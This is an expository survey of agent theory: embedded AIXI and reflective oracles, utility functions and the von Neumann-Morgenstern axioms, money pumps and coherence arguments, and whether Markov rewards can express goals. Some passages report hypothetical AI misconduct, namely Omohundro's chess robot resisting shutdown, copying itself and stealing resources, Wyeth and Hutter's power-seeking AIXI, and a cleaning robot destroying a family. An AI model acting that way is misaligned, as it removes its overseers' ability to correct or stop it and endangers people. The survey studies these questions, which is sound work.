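The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts, using Solomonoff's prior for the whole history. Wyeth and Hutter call this joint AIXI and find that it can fail in a trivial environment where each percept copies the last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct percepts falls towards zero as the sequence gets longer. No program could generate such a sequence, and it isn't known whether joint AIXI would ever produce one by its own choices.

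*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) offers a more complete fix. Each of its agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. The agent is uncertain about its own future actions and learns to predict them as it does everything else. Its predictions are guaranteed to become accurate if the true universe is among its hypotheses, a condition known as a grain of truth.

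To satisfy this condition, Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device from earlier work that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the device. It avoids the contradiction in the halting problem because it may answer at random in borderline cases. With such a device, an agent can include itself among its hypotheses, and two agents can predict each other without an endless regress.

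The repair changes how agents behave towards each other. Suppose an agent and an exact copy of it each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's choice as a fixed fact about the environment will defect, since defecting gives it a higher score whatever the copy does, and both end up with 1. The embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose. It expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

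Solomonoff's prior encourages this kind of reasoning. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because most of the code for the first agent also works for the second. The prior therefore gives more weight to universes in which agents resemble one another.

The embedded agent still maximises expected reward, but the example shows that two agents can do so with the same rewards in the same game and take opposite actions. To predict what a reward maximiser will do, one must also know whether it considers only the effects of its choice or also what the choice reveals. The repaired theory still assumes unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter admire the use of reflective oracles but consider this assumption a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

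### From reward to other utility functions

AIXI's mathematics doesn't depend on reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), the agent maximises the expected value of a utility function that assigns a number to each possible history, so the environment needs to supply only observations. One motive is safety. Wyeth and Hutter think a reward-maximising AIXI would arguably seek power at its makers' expense whatever rewards they gave it, so it would be useful if the makers could specify its goal directly.

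The function u must be continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future make very little difference to it. Otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, with no discount for delay. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9, and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that never presses the button gets nothing.

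Some histories also end early, and u must assign them a value too. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the usual treatment with a "perilous" environment that has two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 50% chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at step 1, 1/4 at step 2, 1/8 at step 3, and so on.

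- Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.
- Always choosing action 2 is worth 2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2/3.

The cautious policy is better because an agent that has ceased to exist collects no more reward.

AIXI faces this problem everywhere, since some of its programs stop producing percepts and it can't identify all of them in advance. The probabilities such a program gives to the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. One can interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of death, but Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance, because the program has merely failed to predict the next percept. They explore a pessimistic rule, under which the agent assumes the worst possible continuation.

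In the perilous environment, this pessimistic rule makes the agent bolder. The lowest possible reward is 1, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, while always choosing action 1 is worth only 1. A utility function over complete histories therefore doesn't determine by itself what AIXI will do, because AIXI's choice also depends on how we interpret the gaps in its predictions.

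This extension shows that a theory of ideal agents can do without reward, but the agents still maximise a utility function. It also makes it very easy for a machine to count as a utility maximiser. For example, a machine that repeats a single action for ever perfectly maximises a continuous utility function. The function equals 1 for a history in which the machine never does anything else, and 1 − 1/2ᵗ for a history in which it first does something else at step t.

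### AIXI and present AI systems

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, still regard AIXI as the best available account of the upper limit of machine intelligence. They compare it to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but doesn't show how to build one. They concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that developers may build superintelligence before anyone connects the theory to practice. They also acknowledge the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for systems meant to be useful in the actual world.

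AIXI's formula has two separable parts. The sum over programs predicts percepts and treats rewards like any other data. The rest uses these predictions to find the action with the highest expected reward. A system with only the first part could learn to predict any computable environment without maximising reward.

Recent work relies more on prediction. Self-AIXI, an agent from 2023, predicts its own future actions and looks only one step ahead for an improvement, whereas AIXI searches through every possible plan. Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining a language model on vast amounts of text may approximate the predictive part of AIXI in practice. Developers following AIXI's design would then add explicit planning. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far models trained with reinforcement learning already plan internally.

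## From consistent preferences to a utility function

AIXI's designers supply its reward or utility function. An older argument, from economics, derives a utility function from the agent's own preferences. If those preferences are consistent in certain ways, the agent behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Several writers on AI have concluded that any sufficiently capable machine will behave like this, because inconsistent preferences lead to avoidable losses.

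### The four axioms

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the basic result, which concerns preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has a probability of 1.

X ≿ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. If X ≿ Y but not Y ≿ X, the agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, it is indifferent. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The axioms are:

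- **Completeness:** for any X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- **Independence:** if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
- **Continuity:** if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. No outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

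The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that X ≿ Y exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for X as for Y.

The proof shows how to find the numbers. Suppose Ana's best possible holiday is in Japan and her worst is at home. We give Japan a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. The axioms guarantee that for some probability p, Ana is indifferent between going to Wales for certain and a lottery that gives Japan with probability p and home otherwise. If p is 0.6, the utility of Wales is 0.6. By independence, we can replace Wales in any lottery with a 60% chance of Japan and a 40% chance of home without changing how much Ana likes the lottery. Every lottery then reduces to some overall chance of Japan, and she prefers the one with the highest chance. If she stays at home otherwise, a 90% chance of Wales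 has a utility of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so she prefers it to a 50% chance of Japan, which has a utility of 0.5.

The figure of 0.6 came from Ana's choices. The theorem doesn't imply that she has this number in her head or multiplies anything by a probability. A machine that looked up its choices in a table could satisfy the axioms just as well as one that calculated them. The theorem therefore supports only reading (a), on which a utility function describes the agent's behaviour, and only for agents whose preferences obey the axioms. It gives no reason to think that any particular agent obeys them, and it doesn't limit what an agent can value. With a fifth axiom, about preferences over time, the utility becomes a sum of rewards.

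Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are for a fair die. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem that derives the probabilities from preferences too. If Ana would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on a fair coin landing heads, for the same £100 prize, she treats rain as more than 50% likely. Savage's axioms ensure that enough comparisons of this kind fix both her probabilities and her utilities.

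### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap to something it prefers. No utility function fits these preferences, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself. The agent starts with A. It pays $1 to swap A for C, $1 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. After three swaps it has A again and is $3 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump.

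Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles. From losses like this he drew a conclusion about AI:

1. An agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility can lose resources and get nothing it values in return.
2. Markets and natural selection punish such weaknesses, but only the ones that competitors are currently exploiting.
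3. An AI that can examine and change its own program will look for every possible weakness and remove those that are not too expensive to fix.
4. In the limit, such an AI will behave as an expected-utility maximiser.

A system that modifies itself could change its goals by accident, so Omohundro also expected it to represent its utility function explicitly, rather than only behave as if it had one, and to protect that function. He predicted that even a chess robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources unless its makers designed it very carefully.

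If the four numbered steps work, they support reading (a). The claim about explicit representation is reading (c), and it depends on what self-modification requires, which the theorem doesn't address. A machine that never rewrites itself wouldn't have this reason to write down its goals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more cautious version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In his example, a hospital administrator has $100 million and wants to save as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and will save three lives, while a liver transplant costs $1 million and will save one. If the administrator pays for the transplant but not the machine, he could swap one for the other, save two more lives and have $900,000 left over. To avoid all waste of this kind, he has to behave roughly as if he had set a price on a life, accepting whatever costs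 less per life and rejecting whatever costs more.

Robert might accept every option below $500,000 a life, reject every option above $600,000, and be offered none in between. A price of $510,000 would then fit his decisions as well as $590,000, and Yudkowsky stresses that neither number has to exist in Robert's head. Yudkowsky likewise concludes only that a powerful AI will look to people, at least approximately, like an expected-utility maximiser if they can't see it wasting resources by its own standards. He concedes that his examples are not proofs, and refers readers to formal results such as the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald.

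### Whether preferences have to be complete

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley searched these formal results for a proof that any agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy unless it can be described as maximising expected utility. He found no such proof. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

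Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's is about losses. Even *AI prediction case study 5*, which criticises Omohundro's inference, wrongly describes the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as showing that any decision process other than expected utility maximisation is exploitable. Dutch book arguments do show that an agent can be led into bets that are certain to lose if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but they don't constrain its preferences. Wald's theorem comes closest, since it connects avoiding dominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

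Completeness rules out what Thornley calls preferential gaps, where an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. An agent with such a gap can still pick an option when it has to, so the fact that it chooses doesn't show that its preferences are complete. Thornley's test is to improve one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take the first if it gains an extra dollar, but someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when the egg comes with a dollar.

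A gap seems to make an agent vulnerable to a money pump. Let A+ be the egg with a dollar, A the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A but has a gap between B and each of them. It might swap A+ for B, since it doesn't prefer A+, and then swap B for A, since it doesn't prefer B. It would end up with the same egg and one dollar less.

Thornley answers that the agent doesn't have to make both swaps. It can follow the rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, it may keep B but won't swap it for A. It loses nothing it cares about by refusing, because it doesn't prefer A to B.

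He also proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades it will be offered and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule could make it act against its preferences only if B is worse than A, so that the agent has to take C, and C is worse than B. By transitivity, C is then also worse than A. An agent that foresaw being left with two options worse than A would have taken A.

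Thornley's agent keeps track of what it has given up, and this gives it a reason to refuse a swap even when it has no preference between the two options. A trader trying to exploit the gap in its preferences therefore can't rely on it to accept whichever swap is convenient.

Gustafsson (2022) offers a more serious defence of completeness in a book that uses money pumps to defend every axiom. Gustafsson also argues against resolute choice, sticking to a plan even when one would now choose differently. A critic of Thornley could object along these lines that A+ is no longer available when the agent chooses between B and A. An agent that had been given B as a present could choose either, so it is odd that a lost option should make a difference.

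It may be odd, but a programmer could easily write such a rule. Thornley's rule is also less demanding than resolute choice usually is, because it never overrides a preference. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI needs a prediction of what capable machines will do. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they do not work against an agent with gaps in its preferences.

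Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley that the title was misleading. He offered a theorem that if an agent puts a price on switching between any two possible worlds, and nobody can pump money out of it, then its preferences can't run in a circle. Shah acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch. Thornley agreed that it was a theorem but pointed out that having non-circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. By the end they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error.

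One of Yudkowsky's examples suggests a better reply to Thornley. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples. Yudkowsky concludes that she should trade as if an orange were worth some fixed number of apples.

Suppose Alice has no view on how many apples an orange is worth, and she follows Thornley's rule. She refuses the last trade and stops with 2 apples and 2 oranges. Neither of her earlier holdings was better in every respect, so she has avoided a dominated outcome. But no fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges explains where she stopped, because 2 of each is at least as good as 8 apples and 1 orange only if an orange is worth at least 6 apples, and at least as good as 3 oranges only if an orange is worth at most 2 apples.

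If Alice can make half a trade, however, she could have given 4 apples for 1 orange and ended up with 4 apples and 2 oranges. That is plainly better than 2 of each, and Thornley's rule would then stop her from settling for 2 of each. The more finely she can divide her trades, the more closely she has to keep to a single exchange rate to avoid waste. So the pressure that Yudkowsky describes applies even to an agent that starts with gaps in its preferences. But Alice's preferences don't determine the rate, and she could use one rate this week and another next week. This supports reading (a) for each set of trades that she plans together, but it doesn't give her one utility function for life.

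Some researchers hope to use such gaps deliberately, to build agents that don't resist being switched off.

### The Allais pattern

Independence has a different problem, which is that people often violate it. The French economist Maurice Allais described the pattern in 1953. Yudkowsky's simplified version has two choices:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
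| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people take A in the first choice and B in the second. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means that

u($1 million) > 0.9 · u($5 million)

and the second means that

0.45 · u($5 million) > 0.5 · u($1 million).

Doubling both sides of the second line gives the opposite of the first, so no utility function over amounts of money fits both preferences. According to Yudkowsky, people should ask whether the extra $4 million would improve their lives at least a ninth as much as the first million would. If so, they should take B both times, and otherwise A both times.

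The second choice is the same as tossing a coin and getting either nothing or the first choice. This allows a money pump. A switch is set to A, the certain million, and a coin toss will decide whether the player gets nothing or the option the switch selects. Before the toss, the player prefers B and pays a penny to move the switch. If the coin allows play to continue, the player faces the first choice, prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back.

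A player can avoid wasting the pennies in at least two ways. One is to resolve in advance to leave the switch at B, which costs one penny and delivers the gamble that looked best at the start. But the player must later turn down a certain million that they would by then prefer, so this is resolute choice of the kind Gustafsson rejects. Alternatively, a player who foresees the change of mind can leave the switch at A without paying anything, but this means giving up the plan that looked best before the toss.

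Another response is that the player's outcomes include more than money. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million brings regret that losing a long shot doesn't. If "nothing, with regret" has a lower utility than "nothing", the usual choices no longer violate independence. Many people may well value the outcomes this way. But if we may redescribe outcomes whenever a preference looks inconsistent, no pattern of choices could count against the theory.

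The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a more direct reason for maximising expected utility. A good decision rule should consider every outcome an act might have and weight each in proportion to its probability. Someone with Allais preferences can accept, as most people would, that likelier outcomes deserve more weight, but still deny that the weight must be exactly proportional.

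People are generally intelligent, and many of them choose this way. Whether or not the pattern is rational, a system can therefore match human ability without satisfying independence over amounts of money. So if outcomes mean sums of money, even reading (a) is not a necessary condition for general intelligence.

### Whether anyone would be exploited

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the argument as a way of predicting what advanced AI will do. In Harris's summary, the prediction depends on three claims, and Bales rejects all of them:

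- AI will avoid exploitation.
- Avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility.
- We can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility.

Thornley's agent is a counterexample to the second claim. The first depends partly on whether removing inconsistencies is worth the effort. A money pump needs someone who knows the agent's preferences, has the right goods to offer and gets to trade repeatedly. An agent could also notice after one circuit that it was back where it started, and refuse to trade again. Avoiding every possible pump in advance is much harder. Checking an agent's preferences among just 1,000 options means looking at 499,500 pairs, and there are infinitely many lotteries over those options. Omohundro allowed for this by limiting his prediction to irrationalities that take few enough resources to remove.

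Being exploitable could still be expensive for some machines. A program that lost a cent on each of a million trades a day would lose $10,000 a day, and its owner would soon fix it or switch it off. This is a reason to expect a trading program to have consistent prices in its own market, but much less reason to expect it to have consistent preferences about things nobody offers to trade with it.

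### Any behaviour fits some utility function

The third claim fails because any behaviour fits some utility function, if utility functions may assign numbers to whole histories. Shah had already made this point familiar in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* constructs such a function by rating whatever history the agent produced above every other. The machine from the theory of AIXI that repeats one action for ever was an example.

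This applies even to the victim of the money pump. If the history in which the agent pays 3 to go from A to C to B and back to A has a utility of 1, and every other history has a utility of 0, then the agent maximises its utility by losing its money to the trader.

According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Shah argues that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. The comment accepts this reasoning but claims that Shah overlooks an important connection between obeying the axioms and pursuing goals.

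The result means that one cannot predict an AI's behaviour from the axioms alone. If the options are whole histories, reading (a) is true of everything and predicts nothing. The axioms rule out a great deal if the options are results, such as which city the traveller ends up in or how much money is left, but then one has to assume that the agent cares about results, which no theorem proves. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off only because he assumes that it values future games of chess.

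Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah. She takes goal-directed behaviour to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and holds that coherence arguments do create a pressure towards it. This is plausible for an agent that already has many preferences about results, some of which conflict. If it resolves the conflicts, it would most naturally end up ranking results more consistently. It is unlikely to come to prefer the exact history in which it kept losing money instead.

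Training could have a similar effect. If engineers reward a system for results, a policy that runs in circles will score badly, and training will tend to remove it. This is a good reason to expect fewer wasteful circles, but it comes from reading (b) because it depends on how the engineers trained the system. How far it works is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure how consistent language models' choices are.

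### Utilities of events

Even an agent with perfectly consistent preferences need not have the kind of utility function that theorists usually imagine, which assigns a number to each complete description of a possible world, or to each complete history. Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, objects to this picture but keeps expected utility. He prefers a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker that assigns utilities to events. An event is anything that might be true, such as "the picnic goes ahead", and it leaves most facts about the world open.

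The theory requires the utilities of events to fit together. If A and B can't both happen, then

U(A or B) = [P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

where P is the agent's probability. Suppose that a sunny picnic has a utility of 8 and a rainy one 0, and that sun is three times as likely as rain. The utility of the picnic is then 6. An agent could equally begin with the 6 and only later consider the weather, as long as the utilities it then gives to sun and rain average out to 6. It can go on dividing events more finely, and it never has to reach a complete world.

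This helps with goals that no program could evaluate by inspecting a history. Suppose a history is worth 1 if somebody ever presses a certain button and 0 if nobody does. A program reading the history step by step could never return 0, because somebody might still press the button later. But an agent can assign a utility of 1 to the event "somebody eventually presses the button" and 0 to its opposite, estimate their probabilities and act on those estimates.

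Bolker and Jeffrey's result is another representation theorem, so it too supports only reading (a), but it affects how one would test reading (c). A researcher who searched a machine for a component that scores complete worlds might find none, even if the machine stored values for many separate events and adjusted them to be consistent with one another.

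## Which goals a reward signal can express

A utility function can score a whole history at once, but reinforcement learning needs a single number at each step, which the agent adds up over time. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of these numbers. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes this assumption as central to current reinforcement learning theory but questions whether rewards can express every meaningful goal.

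### "Reward is enough"

In "Reward is enough" (2021), Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup proposed that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They argued that an agent maximising a reward in a rich environment would develop these abilities. This differs from the reward hypothesis, which holds that a reward can express any goal. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, even if some human goals can't be written as rewards, an agent might become intelligent by pursuing a goal that can.

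*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports the example of a squirrel whose reward might be to survive as long as possible, to reproduce or to avoid pain. Whichever the reward is, the squirrel will do better if it can recognise food, remember where it buried some and keep rivals away from it. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) quotes a similar argument about a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. The robot needs perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, memory to find them, language to predict future mess from conversation, and social intelligence to encourage children to make less mess. On this argument, all these abilities would arise because they help to keep the kitchen clean.

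Glukhov objects that a robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. That danger is a good reason not to build the robot, but it hardly counts against the claim about intelligence, because the robot would need a great deal of perception and planning to kill people who resisted.

A more basic weakness is that the argument assumes an agent that already maximises reward successfully. It shows which abilities such an agent would need, but not that training with a reward would produce the agent, or that nothing else could produce the same abilities. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and criticises it for lacking specific evidence.

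Glukhov illustrates this vagueness with the typical innovator, who can expect to gain almost nothing financially, or even to lose a little, yet still innovates. A defender of the thesis can add "personal fulfilment" to the innovator's reward, but the thesis then becomes untestable, as expected utility theory does if we can redescribe outcomes however we like.

### Rewards that depend on the whole history

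Defining "goal" makes the reward hypothesis precise enough to test. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. The definition leaves out the environment because the environment only affects which histories are likely. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the histories it tends to produce are always at least as good as the other's.

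If the preferences satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, some utility function u over histories represents them. The reward for each step can then simply be the change in utility:

r = u(history after the step) − u(history before the step)

Suppose a robot's owner assigns a utility of 10 to a trip to the kitchen and then the front door, 4 to a trip straight to the front door, and 0 to a trip that ends in the kitchen. Each reward is the change in utility since the previous stop, so the trip through the kitchen brings rewards of 0 and then 10, and the direct trip brings a reward of 4. The rewards always add up to the utility of the whole trip, because every intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once.

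The subtraction is essential. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and stays motivated by trying to beat the previous day's time. If she rewards herself for each improvement and loses nothing when she gets slower, she can earn the most reward by slowing down and speeding up again forever. She can prevent this by subtracting as much reward for getting slower as she adds for an equal improvement.

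Given the four axioms, the reward hypothesis is almost trivially true. But the reward for reaching the front door is 10 or 4 depending on where the robot has been, so whoever issues the reward has to remember the route. In general they would have to remember the entire history, and there are far too many possible histories for an agent to learn the value of each. Researchers therefore prefer Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest observation and action.

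### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, consisting of an observation and an action, and let A and B be two ways in which things could continue. The history t·A is t followed by A. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that each step t has a number γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that for every A and B:

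u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting t first may therefore shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't enlarge or reverse that difference. It must also shrink the difference by the same proportion for every pair of continuations.

If γ(t) is 1, for example, and t is an hour in a queue, the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries:

- an even chance of "queue, then concert" or "dull evening"
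- an even chance of "queue, then dull evening" or "concert"

Each lottery has the same chance of an hour in the queue, and the agent doesn't mind which evening the queue delays. An impatient agent, which would rather delay the dull evening, has a γ(t) below 1.

The form of the reward follows in one step. Let B be the empty history, which has a utility of 0, so that t·B is just t. If we write r(t) for the utility of t by itself, the equation becomes, for any history h:

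u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Applying the same rule to h, and then to what remains of it, gives the discounted sum r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + …, in which each reward depends only on its own step. The theorem's converse also holds, so preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if some Markov reward and discount represent them. The discount can vary from step to step. If it is always 1, the agent maximises total reward. A discount of 0 makes all later rewards irrelevant, as when a game ends.

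The robot's trip breaks the fifth axiom. Going to the front door is worth 4 more than stopping at the start, but 10 more than stopping in the kitchen, so γ for the kitchen step would have to be 2.5. The owner could instead reward the robot for entering the kitchen, but this would also reward trips that end there, which the owner considers worthless.

### A bell in one of two rooms

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine that Alice wants an agent, Bob, to perform a task and can communicate it only through a Markov reward. Alice can define the task by listing the policies she finds acceptable. A reward then expresses the task if it makes every acceptable policy optimal and every other policy worse. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no such reward.

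Their most interesting counterexample has two states and two actions, and the task is to act differently in the two states. Imagine a robot that moves back and forth between two rooms whatever it does, and that should ring a bell in exactly one of them. Let x₁ be the total discounted reward it gets over time from always ringing in the first room, and x₀ the total from always staying silent there. Let y₁ and y₀ be the same totals for the second room. The four policies are then worth:

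| Policy | Value | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Ring in the first room only | x₁ + y₀ | yes |
| Ring in the second room only | x₀ + y₁ | yes |
| Ring in both | x₁ + y₁ | no |
| Ring in neither | x₀ + y₀ | no |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to x₁ + x₀ + y₁ + y₀, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. Whatever numbers Alice chooses, the acceptable policies therefore can't both be better than both unacceptable ones. If she makes both acceptable policies optimal, all four are optimal.

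Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom. The better action in the second room is the opposite of what the robot did in the first, so its first action reverses the preference between ringing and silence, which the axiom forbids. A reward can express the task if the robot has a richer state. For example, if its observation includes what it did in the previous room, it can receive a reward of 1 for doing the opposite.

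In another counterexample, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two, because the agent never collects a reward there. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies produce identical histories, so a goal about what happens can't favour either. The reply seems right, although people do care about what a machine would do in an emergency that never comes. If they think the emergency is possible, the environment should include some chance of it, and the policies will then produce different histories.

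Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting included tasks that no Markov reward could express, and expressible tasks became rarer as the acceptable policies became less alike. The result shows that the bell example is not a rare exception, though random tasks may not resemble the tasks people care about.

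The researchers also found a fast algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tested one of its rewards on a small grid with a goal square and a fire, where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. With the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, a standard learning program learned policies slightly different from the very cautious ones the researchers wanted. With the algorithm's reward, it learned one of those cautious policies. However, the algorithm needs a complete description of the environment. Also, even if a task can be expressed by a reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

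### Caution about risk

Many people prefer a certain payment of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble pays 5.5 on average. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask whether a reward can express this caution. It can for a single choice, for example if the reward is the square root of the payment. The certain payment then gives a reward of √5, or about 2.24, while the gamble gives an average reward of half of √11, or about 1.66.

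When the cautious agent receives several payments, it cares about the square root of their total. A payment of 16 raises this from 0 to 4 if the agent has nothing, but only from 3 to 5 if it already has 9, so the reward for the same payment must be 4 in one case and 2 in the other. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't express any such curved function of the total. But this goal breaks only the fifth axiom, so a Markov reward can express it once the agent's observations include a running total.

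Other forms of caution violate independence, and giving the agent memory doesn't fix this. Suppose an agent maximises its average total minus three times the variance, a measure of how widely the total varies. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its average total is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so it scores 0.75. If it always chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1 and it scores 1. If the agent has memory, though, a reward for choosing the opposite would produce this behaviour.

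However, no reward can reproduce the agent's whole ranking of gambles. The agent prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1. But a coin toss for 2 or nothing has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores −2, while a coin toss for 1 or nothing scores −0.25. The agent would therefore choose to toss for 1, although tossing for 2 gives more if it wins and the same if it loses. The independence axiom seems right here, and a variance penalty is a poor way to describe caution. The Allais pattern also breaks independence, but it is harder to dismiss because neither of its usual choices is plainly worse than the alternative.

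### Constraints

Engineers often want a system to maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Suppose a factory maximises its profit, x, and its average emissions must not exceed a limit. Let y be the amount by which emissions fall below the limit, so the average of y must be at least 0. The factory has three plans, and it can also toss a coin each day to choose between two of them:

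| Plan | Average x | Average y | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | yes |
| B | 3 | −1 | no |
| C | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Even mix of A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Even mix of B and C | 1.5 | 0 | yes |

A beats B because B exceeds the limit. The independence axiom then requires an even mix of A and C to beat an even mix of B and C. But the mix of B and C wins because it stays within the limit and makes more profit. No utility function fits these preferences, even one that depends on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constraints can conflict with the axioms.

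The same plans also violate continuity. Because C ranks between A and B, continuity requires some mix of A and B to be better than C. Any mix that includes B, however rarely, exceeds the limit and is worse than C.

A common remedy is to give emissions a weight λ and maximise x + λy. Plan B scores highest when λ is below 1.5, and plan C does when λ is above 1.5. At 1.5, B, C and every mix of them score the same. The even mix of B and C is the best plan within the limit, but no value of λ makes it the only plan with the highest score.

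Whether this is a serious problem depends on what the constraint means. If the limit applies to the year's total emissions, the factory can treat the whole year as one history. Its utility can be its profit if it stays within the limit and a very low number otherwise. This satisfies the four axioms, and the factory can turn the utility into rewards by keeping a running total of emissions. This approach fails only for a limit on average emissions across possible outcomes. Few regulators would want such a limit, because a factory that tossed a coin once to choose between a very dirty year and a very clean one would comply even if the coin picked the dirty year.

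### Several rewards

Vamplew and colleagues accept that intelligence may involve maximising reward, but deny that a single number is enough. They argue that animals must balance hunger, thirst, pain and social life, and that a useful AGI would have to balance many human concerns. They would therefore give an agent several rewards and keep them separate.

Skalse and Abate support part of this case with a theorem. Suppose a designer has several Markov rewards and a rule for ranking policies by their expected totals. A single Markov reward can give the same ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards also does. With few exceptions, this excludes:

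- giving one reward strict priority over another
- making the lowest of the totals as high as possible
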